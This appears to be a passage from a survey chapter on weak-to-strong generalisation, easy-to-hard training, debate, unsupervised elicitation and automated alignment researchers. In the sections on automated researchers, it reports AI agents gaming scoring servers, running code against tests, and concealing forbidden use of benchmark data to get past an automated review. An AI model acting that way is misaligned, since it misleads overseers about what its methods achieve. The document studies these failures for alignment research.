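Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels to identify the concept but tries to avoid errors in them. Burns and colleagues describe it as a variant of their own problem, in which the supervisor labels the easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. A human simulator would fit these labels as well as an honest reporter would, but no better, because they contain no mistakes for it to reproduce. However, people have to know which cases are easy. A reviewer who has never thought about empty files would consider a short program easy, confidently approve it and miss that it crashes when given one.

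Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. Their four datasets covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and maths word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, number of reasoning steps, question length, answer length, and how hard the question was for smaller language models. Easy maths problems, for instance, took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. Most of the results come from the base model Llama 2 70B, which was either given eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160.

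To measure success, they calculated the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the model's scores after training on easy or hard examples, and "unsupervised" is its score with no examples. If the easy score is 58 per cent, the hard score 60 and the unsupervised score 50, the SGR is 8 out of 10 points, or 80 per cent. Unlike PGR, the SGR excludes ability that the model shows without any training.

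The SGR was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. For college-level questions, high-school examples in the prompt worked as well as college examples. A wide enough gap in difficulty did lower the SGR, to 74 per cent with examples from eighth-grade science, but even third-grade examples gave 57 per cent. Model size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, made little difference.

Hase and colleagues also compared a clean, easy dataset with a hard, error-prone one, which is close to the choice between easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training. They simulated labelling errors, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On the college questions, easy data gave better results once the error rates reached 10 per cent for easy questions and 20 per cent for hard ones. Easy data also gave better results more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much and the budget was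 fixed. Real errors on hard questions would follow a pattern more often than the simulated ones, which should strengthen the case for easy data.

A handful of easy questions can't have taught the model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples led it to answer according to some internal representation of truth, which applies to easy and hard questions alike. Teaching the answer format was not enough on its own, because when the team tried trivially simple questions in the same format, performance varied with how hard the examples were. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. People had also reliably answered all of the "hard" questions, so the results may not extend to questions that people can't settle with any amount of effort.

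Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, separated writing solutions from judging them. They used competition mathematics problems with five official levels of difficulty, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They used the easy problems to train one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. They reasoned that judging is easier than writing, so the evaluator might generalise to hard problems better than the first model.

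They first used the evaluator for weighted voting. The writer produces many solutions, and each final answer's score is the sum of the evaluator's scores for the solutions that reach it. With 34 billion parameters and 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted voting solved 52.5 per cent of a test set covering all five levels. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.4 per cent, even when the writer had trained on all levels. The advantage over plain voting was larger on harder problems.

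Sun and colleagues then used the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning, which raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent. This beat an earlier model trained on all levels, which scored 33.0 per cent, and they present it as a main result. But the improvement was mostly on easy problems, where the score rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260. The team also used 500 further problems from all five levels to choose when to stop training, so they relied on some correct answers to hard problems. The voting results are better evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation.

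A smaller experiment with programs is closer to the bank software. The evaluator learned only from introductory programming problems. When it picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent for a 34-billion-parameter model, and the share of competition problems rose from 0 to 3 per cent.

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

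1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

so it has an even chance when the two are equal and an 88 per cent chance when its ability is 2 higher. Fitting this formula to all the results gives every question a difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten groups each, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training on one group of questions mostly helped on groups of similar difficulty. The gain shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups grew, and with large gaps the model sometimes did worse than before training. This held for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Kordi and colleagues also found that the usual human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were only weakly related to what models found hard. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because their "hard" sets contained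 many questions that were easy for a model.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so there was probably less left to elicit than in a base model. They also measured the gain over the starting model, while Hase and colleagues measured the gain from easy data as a share of the gain from hard data (the SGR). On the school science questions, training on one group of data rarely helped with another, so an SGR would mean little there.

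The definition of difficulty matters because human difficulty determines which labels people can supply, while model difficulty determines what the model can learn from them. Oversight is most needed for questions that are hard for people but within the model's ability. If many of these questions are easy for the model, Kordi and colleagues' results are less worrying for oversight than for attempts to extend what models can do.

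The difficulty of training problems may also matter less when the feedback is richer than a label. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports on distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model's own solutions word by word. Students trained on grade-school problems and students trained on extremely hard ones scored within two points of each other on average, and both generally scored lower than students trained on a varied mixture. However, distillation requires a teacher that is capable on the training questions.

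In practice, weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard training overlap. A developer who discards doubtful weak labels will tend to keep the easy questions, because a weak supervisor gets those right. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that such filtering can make the student worse at generalising to hard questions.

### Improving the supervisor

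Scalable oversight tries to improve the labels instead of relying on the student to improve on them. In his lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase sums up its aim as "improve our evaluation ability" and that of weak-to-strong generalisation as "just generalize correctly". He lists easy-to-hard work under the second heading. Burns and colleagues add that oversight methods usually exploit some structure in the problem. For example, a method may split a task into parts that people can judge, or rely on an answer being easier to check than to produce.

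In debate, a well-known example, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested this with expert models that had information the judges lacked. According to the abstract reproduced by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, debate raised non-expert models' accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent and people's from 60 to 88 per cent.

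Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that the two approaches are compatible ways of dealing with weak supervision. Jan Leike, who took part in the original weak-to-strong study, makes a similar case in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). He writes that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. Since neither does, a developer can use oversight to improve the labels and then rely on the student to generalise beyond them.

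How much debate adds to weak-to-strong training depends on which of the supervisor's errors it removes. Suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the strong ceiling is 80 per cent and the PGR is 0.6, so the student reaches 72 per cent. If debate raises the supervisor's accuracy to 70 per cent and the PGR stays the same, the student reaches 76 per cent. But debate might mainly correct careless errors, which the student would have ignored anyway, and leave the errors that all the raters share, which the student copies. The PGR could then fall to 0.2, and the student would still reach only 72 per cent. Debate helps much more if it exposes the shared errors.

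Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the combination of debate and weak-to-strong training on the language datasets from OpenAI's study. Copies of the strong model debated each question, and the weak model trained on golden labels with the debate as context. The weak model then labelled data for the strong one. Since a small model struggled to use long arguments, the researchers combined several weak models into one supervisor. The resulting strong models did better than those trained with the weak-to-strong method alone, and the researchers conclude that a weak model can extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong one. However, the weak model could use golden labels to learn when to believe the debaters. People judging superhuman work would have to learn this on questions they can answer and hope that it carries over to questions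 they can't.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a simpler version. Over several rounds, two auxiliary models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question. The weak model reads only their final explanations before it labels the answer, and the strong student trains on that label.

Debate needs a judge who can follow it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic problems improved on their baselines when the judge's ability was above a certain threshold. The judges above this threshold included two strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 (judging debates by Opus 4.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (judging debates by Gemini 3.1 Pro).

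*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that weaker judges gain more from a longer debate, provided they can use it. The experimenters trained a model by reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI judge. To weaken the judge, they switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. During training, the judge's verdicts stayed most accurate when it saw an answer, an opponent's turn and a response, less accurate without the response, and least accurate with the answer alone. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Preliminary runs with a full-strength judge showed no benefit from the extra response.

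Small models may also be poor stand-ins for human judges, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The lack of improvement in weaker models conflicts with the gains that Khan and colleagues found for non-expert models, unless the weaker judges fell below a threshold like the one in Elasky and colleagues' study. If people do benefit more from debate, experiments with small models as judges underestimate how much it would improve human supervision.

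Few experiments compare these approaches. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that his own experiments at OpenAI had not measured what they should have, and he called for a clean experiment that compares the methods directly.

### Written principles and automatic labels

Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with a constitution. People would write the principles, ICM would label which replies follow them, and people would check the model's interpretation with help from oversight methods such as AI critiques.

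This would supply some of what pure unsupervised elicitation lacks. The principles identify the concept in words, and people no longer have to apply them to thousands of cases they can't judge. Constitutional AI already uses AI feedback based on written principles, but as Burns and colleagues point out, it still starts with a round of RLHF, so raters' errors can enter there. ICM works on a base model that has had no RLHF.

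The final check matters because a model can misread a principle and still apply it consistently. For example, if one principle is that a program should do what the user asked on every input, the model might take "every input" to mean every input that a reviewer is likely to try. Its labels would then predict one another well and contain no contradictions, so ICM's score would not reveal the misreading. An engineer could find it by taking sound programs, adding a bug that makes them crash on empty files, and checking which version the model prefers.

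A few dozen such tests would take far less work than labelling 5,000 pairs. But they can reveal only the misreadings somebody thinks to test for. They also rely on the model treating a planted flaw the same way as one nobody can detect, which is a form of easy-to-hard generalisation.

Wen and colleagues did not test this whole arrangement, and their assistant used a single sentence instead of a constitution. It did worse on maths and code, and they suspect this is because commercial human labels are better for such clear-cut tasks. If so, it would make sense to keep human labels where people can check the answer and use ICM for other tasks.

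### Aligning an automated researcher first

A more modest plan is to align a model only about as capable as a human alignment researcher, and then have it work out how to align more capable ones. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever made this OpenAI's goal. The plan resembles size bootstrapping, except that each model contributes research instead of labels. The first model would be at most slightly more capable than its supervisors, so a method that fails for vastly superhuman models might still be good enough to align it.

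Some of this research has begun. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how the AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each started from a different vague suggestion. They ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their methods to a server that returned the PGR. The work took five days and about 800 hours of agents' time, and cost about $18,000.

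Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and says that most alignment problems are not as neat. Its plan for the others depends on the agents finding weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains. Developers could then use those methods to train the agents to evaluate "fuzzier" work, such as how well someone has defined the scope of a research project.

Even with an objective score, some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In effect, it had moved from weak-to-strong generalisation to unsupervised elicitation, which raised the score but defeated the purpose of the experiment. Another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct but ran them against tests instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified both.

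Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems: ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and reading the scores. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (exploiting flaws in a reward) of the distance to a perfect score. On average, they also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours each but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried well over a hundred methods for most failures. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that running many experiments helps than that the agents have better ideas.

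Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because of an objection from Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass undetected. Chen and colleagues give scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as examples of such tasks. But these are the problems the strategy most needs an automated researcher to solve.

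Suppose the researcher proposes a new elicitation method and reports that it works on ten datasets with answer keys. People can check that result, but they can only argue about whether the method will also work on questions that nobody can answer, and a subtly wrong argument may look as good as a sound one. The researcher could mislead people without intending to. If its training rewarded research that human reviewers liked, it could learn to write convincing papers, just as a code model learns to write programs that raters approve.

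Cheating would also be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they detected it. Some agents had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past an automated review. The reviewer could compare the code with explicit rules and with the agent's description of its method. A reviewer assessing an argument about why a method should work on superhuman models would have much less to compare it with.

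Anthropic's plan for fuzzier work is one possible answer, but it relies on weak-to-strong methods whose reliability on such work is in doubt. Success in many domains with answer keys would make it more plausible that the methods work on fuzzier tasks, but wouldn't prove it. Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower role for agents, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. This avoids much of the objection by keeping the agents on measurable tasks, but people must still decide how to measure success at tasks they can't judge.

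## Do the reported gains hold up on new data and larger models?

In 2026 several teams re-examined the most impressive results in unsupervised elicitation and weak-to-strong generalisation, using simpler methods, more data, new tasks or a larger model. Some of the gains held up, but others shrank, often because the original benchmark had a feature that made the task easier than it looked.

### Simpler methods on the same datasets

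ICM labels examples one at a time and checks at each step how well all the labels predict one another. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether this compute-heavy search is necessary. They used the four datasets from the original study and tried labelling methods that need much less compute, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model for the maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. The model is less accurate with no examples in its prompt than with many golden-labelled examples, and they calculated what share of this gap each method closed.

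The team's crudest method was to put two training examples in the prompt, label one true and the other false at random, and ask the model to judge a new example. This closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, where the model compares two replies from an assistant, a single randomly labelled example brought the model's accuracy within a percentage point of its accuracy with golden-labelled examples.

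Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what the task looks like and that it should answer "True" or "False". A base model given only a claim is unlikely to treat it as a question to answer. Much of the gain from elicitation methods on these datasets therefore comes from making the task clear, which almost any examples can do.

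On the maths problems, random labels took the model to only about 61 per cent, against about 68 with golden labels. Few-shot bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own predictions back as examples in its next prompt, closed most of the remaining distance:

1. Ask the model to judge a batch of training examples with nothing else in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these judgements, half of them "true" and half "false", into the prompt and judge a new batch.
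3. Put 128 of the new judgements into the prompt and judge the test questions.

The most successful version also repairs contradictions between rounds. For each maths problem, it finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct, then marks every solution with that answer as true and the rest as false. This closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. The team also fine-tuned the model on such labels, using its latest version to label 512 examples at a time. That recovered 91 to 99 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

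Wen and colleagues credited most of ICM's performance to mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues never calculated it, and they credit bootstrapping and the repair of contradictions. In the online discussion of Wen and colleagues' announcement, another person replicating ICM also found consistency to be a much larger factor. The two explanations partly overlap. When the model reads a prompt full of earlier labels, it chooses a new label that is predictable from them. Bootstrapping therefore tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it, and the search seems dispensable.

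Some of the original gap may also have come from a stray space at the end of the ICM study's prompts. Llama models normally treat a space as part of the word that follows it, and in their training text a separate space usually comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with no examples and more with randomly labelled ones. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 per cent accuracy with no examples and about 78 per cent with golden-labelled examples, compared with about 65 and 80 per cent in the original study. They aren't sure that the prompt explains the difference. But if their figures are right, the gap for elicitation to close on that task was about three points rather than fifteen.

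### More data and repeated runs

The original study used about 2,000 training examples per task. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and the maths problems, contain more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. With golden labels, results improved by about 10 points. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some runs collapsed to 50 to 55 per cent, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start, instead of relabelling during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still did not improve results.

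Shrivastava and colleagues think that a large set of golden labels teaches the model something new, whereas a small set only elicits what it already knows. A method that relies on the model's own knowledge can't replace that teaching, but this is no objection where golden labels don't exist. It does change the meaning of the headline result, because ICM matched golden labels on a set small enough that the golden labels were also doing little more than elicitation.

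They did not run ICM on the larger sets, and the computation required would have made that very hard. ICM rechecks every existing label each time it decides on a new one, and each check takes a pass through the model. Labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 passes, which is about 33,000 for 256 examples, 2 million for 2,000 and 450 million for 30,000. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

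More worryingly, Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried, even though they used the published code and confirmed the settings with the original team. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46, worse than guessing, before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 per cent and drifted down to 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given better figures, but they considered this unfair because finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

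One of the original researchers did reproduce the findings with separately written code, so ICM probably works in some set-ups and fails in others. That would be tolerable if users could check the results, but on a task that nobody can judge, they would have no labels to tell a run at 75 per cent from one at 46.

On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rules revealed part of the answer. The dataset lists several answers to each question, and two answers had to get the same label if their golden labels matched and different labels if they didn't. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four count as false, so the rule requires them to be labelled either all true or all false. A model that knows London is a capital can label all four correctly without considering Saint Petersburg.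 The all-true labelling also looks implausible because four cities can't all be the biggest.

This leak probably explains only part of ICM's 90.9 per cent, because removing the rules in the original study lowered its TruthfulQA results only moderately. mychiffonn's *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small re-implementation without the consistency repair, scored only 56 to 60 per cent on 100 examples. But it used a different model, so the lower score can't be attributed to the missing rules. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky rule to make their figures comparable, so their TruthfulQA results may also be too high.

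### ICM on moral judgements

An independent team had more success with ICM on moral questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested whether four base models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, could judge everyday morality without human labels. One of their datasets, Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on matters such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Because ICM takes so much compute, they ran it on a random sample of 2,024 judgements.

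ICM's labels agreed with the human judgements at least 81 per cent of the time for every model, and more often than the answers from the same models' chat versions. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the gains depended on the kind of moral reasoning. ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense morality but only from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of weighing consequences. This notion of pleasantness may also not have been salient enough for ICM to find.

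A third test measured social bias. It combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and checked how consistently a model affirmed them. Base models failed in 11.97 per cent of cases, chat models in 9.85 per cent, and ICM in 4.1 per cent. But a model that called every statement true would presumably make no errors here, and ICM's score favours uniform labels when no contradiction rule prevents them. Some of the improvement may come from this tendency rather than from less bias.

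The study is the best independent evidence that ICM can work on new tasks. However, it compares ICM only with ordinary prompting and human labels, so bootstrapping, which takes less compute, might have done as well. The answer key also consists of human opinions. Base models are trained on an enormous amount of human opinion about right and wrong, and ICM appears to be good at recovering it. This could save a lot of labelling, but the study doesn't show what ICM would do on a question that most people get wrong.

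### An automated search for weak-to-strong methods

Anthropic's AI agents produced the largest gain in weak-to-strong training, raising the PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Wen and colleagues explain in the technical post *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two models differed widely in performance, that the small model was still better than chance, and that each training run took less than two hours.

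They prepared three tasks, each with a test on similar data and another on data from a different or harder source.

| Task | What the model judges | Training data and similar test | Different or harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
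| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The human baseline of 0.23 was the best result that any of four earlier methods achieved on the chat task: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' computers, but the agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help unless the limit was extremely strict, because the agents rationed them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore served as a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The best of hundreds of scores on such a set will be somewhat too high. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23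 to 0.97, but the methods still need to be tested on other data.

One of the winning ideas, with a PGR of 0.93, combines the weak labels with contrast-consistent search:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. Of the probe's two possible readings, choose the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Give each pair a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number ε.
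3. Draw a new training set in which pairs with high weights appear more often, and fine-tune the student on it for one pass.
4. Improve the student further without labels, by trying small random changes to its weights and moving towards those that make its judgements more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.
5. Do all of this 16 times and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

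Suppose the weak supervisor prefers reply A with a confidence of 0.7. If the probe also prefers A, with a confidence of 0.9, the pair gets a weight of 0.9. If the probe prefers B and ε is 0.1 (an invented value), the weight is 0.07, and the pair appears about a thirteenth as often. When the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the method mostly drops the pair rather than deciding which is right.

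The score in step 4 is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|,

where p is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and q its probability that B is better when B comes first. A student that gives A 0.9 in one order and B 0.1 in the other is consistent, and scores 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16.

The method uses the weak labels to identify the concept, which CCS can't do alone, and the probe to remove many of the supervisor's errors. It can't remove errors that the supervisor and the probe share, because it gives a high weight to pairs on which they agree. Shared errors may be rare with a half-billion-parameter supervisor, but they could be common with human supervisors if the probe picks up what people tend to believe.

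### From chat to code, and to Claude

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' ideas to the maths and code tasks, allowing themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements from before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths. Someone supervising code without golden labels would find it hard to know how good those judgements are.

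The team also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of chat preferences. The news summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about each pair of replies, based on the supervisor's confidence and on which reply the untrained student prefers under several wordings of the question, and corrects the labels accordingly. On Sonnet 4 it improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

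The researchers attribute the result to a weak starting signal, because Sonnet 4's base model showed preferences between the replies that were too slight to correct many labels. They had asked it to answer only "A" or "B", and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal. They may be right, and one test of one method is little evidence about larger models in general. But it is the only production-scale test they report, and it found no gain. Searching for methods on small models can also miss those that need a more capable student. For instance, ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small pair of models but might work on a larger pair.

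Some agents cheated by exploiting the scoring. They trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest, or used the scoring server to learn about the test answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

The most instructive shortcut was to pick the most common answer to each maths problem. This works because the data contain many solutions to the same problem, and correct solutions agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. It would not work for someone with only one solution to check. Wen and colleagues found that, on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the harder, out-of-distribution test, probably because the team had built both datasets in the same way. New questions are therefore not enough to expose such shortcuts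 if the new data are structured like the old.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Weak-to-strong training gives different results when the test data come from people with other standards. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness and three harmlessness. For each dataset, a small model supervised a larger one in the usual way. The team then tested the larger model, without further training, on new pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets about the same quality. They used a Llama pair with about one and eight billion parameters and a Qwen pair with about two and eight billion. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

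The table shows the percentage of pairs that the Llama models judged correctly after training on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9 | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| Student, anchored (explained below) | 77.6 | 71.8 | 61.2 |
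| Strong ceiling | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |

After plain fine-tuning, the student did reasonably well on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. With the confidence loss, the student fell below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but did clearly better than plain fine-tuning on the other two datasets. A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would have chosen plain fine-tuning, the method that generalised worse.

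Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere. Both the student and its supervisor were less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, but the student's advantage carried over rather well. In their tests, the student with plain fine-tuning beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 cases on unfamiliar datasets. Its average lead there was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on familiar data.

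The weak labels also caused only a small part of the loss. On unfamiliar data, the student was on average 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on golden labels from that data. When the team replaced the weak labels with golden ones from the student's original dataset, the gap was still 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for 1.15. Most of the loss came from applying one group's preferences to another's data, which better weak-to-strong methods can do little to fix.

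The datasets differ in reply length and in who judged the replies. The average preferred reply has 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People chose the better reply in both, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. Some of the student's "errors" on a new dataset may therefore be real disagreements about what makes a reply good. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these from failures to generalise.

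They suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards quirks of the original dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two models' activations as they read a reply. ANCHOR reduced the part of the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, and it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4 per cent that both its supervisor and the student trained without it achieved.

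The same tables show that PGR can mislead when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97 and the ceiling model 88.05, a gap of 0.08 points. The student trained with the confidence loss scored 89.20, which is 1.2 points above the supervisor but gives a PGR of more than 15.

### What tuning on one benchmark rewards

Several of these high scores depended on conditions that a real task may not offer. The rule for TruthfulQA linked answers by their golden labels, the maths data contained many solutions to each problem, and one of the agents' methods needed a student that was already good at the task.

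Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measured the effect directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, their search for ways to reduce known failures of language models. Their agents normally had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. In one experiment, the agents saw the score on only one benchmark, which tested for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9 per cent on a third, meaning the model got worse.

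The team repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three groups of agents each tuned their methods on a different benchmark and made progress on it, but almost none of that progress carried over to the other two. A model can also score better on a single benchmark of harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests, and on two of the three benchmarks these had improved the score far more than the accepted methods.

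Tuning on several benchmarks worked much better. For all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the top method then beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the researchers audited some of the prompt-injection methods separately, the top method was only slightly safer than one from the middle of the ranking. In the audit, another AI model plays out scenarios and grades the behaviour, with lower grades being safer. The untrained model got 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it is unclear whether safety really levels off as benchmark scores rise.

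Testing on several benchmarks helps less if they all make the task easier in the same way. Canavan and colleagues argue that this is true of the usual datasets for unsupervised elicitation. In these datasets, no other feature is more salient than the truth, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. When they built datasets without these advantages, none of the methods they tried was reliable.

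## When do the methods find something other than the truth?

A set of labels can be coherent but have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose someone labels a thousand programs "working" if the code contains comments and "broken" if it doesn't. The labels don't contradict one another, and a model that sees enough of them can predict the rest. Coherence shows that the labels follow some rule, but not which one. Because of this identification problem, an unsupervised method needs something besides coherence to find correctness rather than comments. In practice, it tends to find whatever is most salient to the model.

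### Any feature can pass the consistency test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the "yes" text the probability h and the "no" text the probability 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

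[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) is h, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. No probe can have a lower loss, so a probe that counts letters does as well as one that detects truth.

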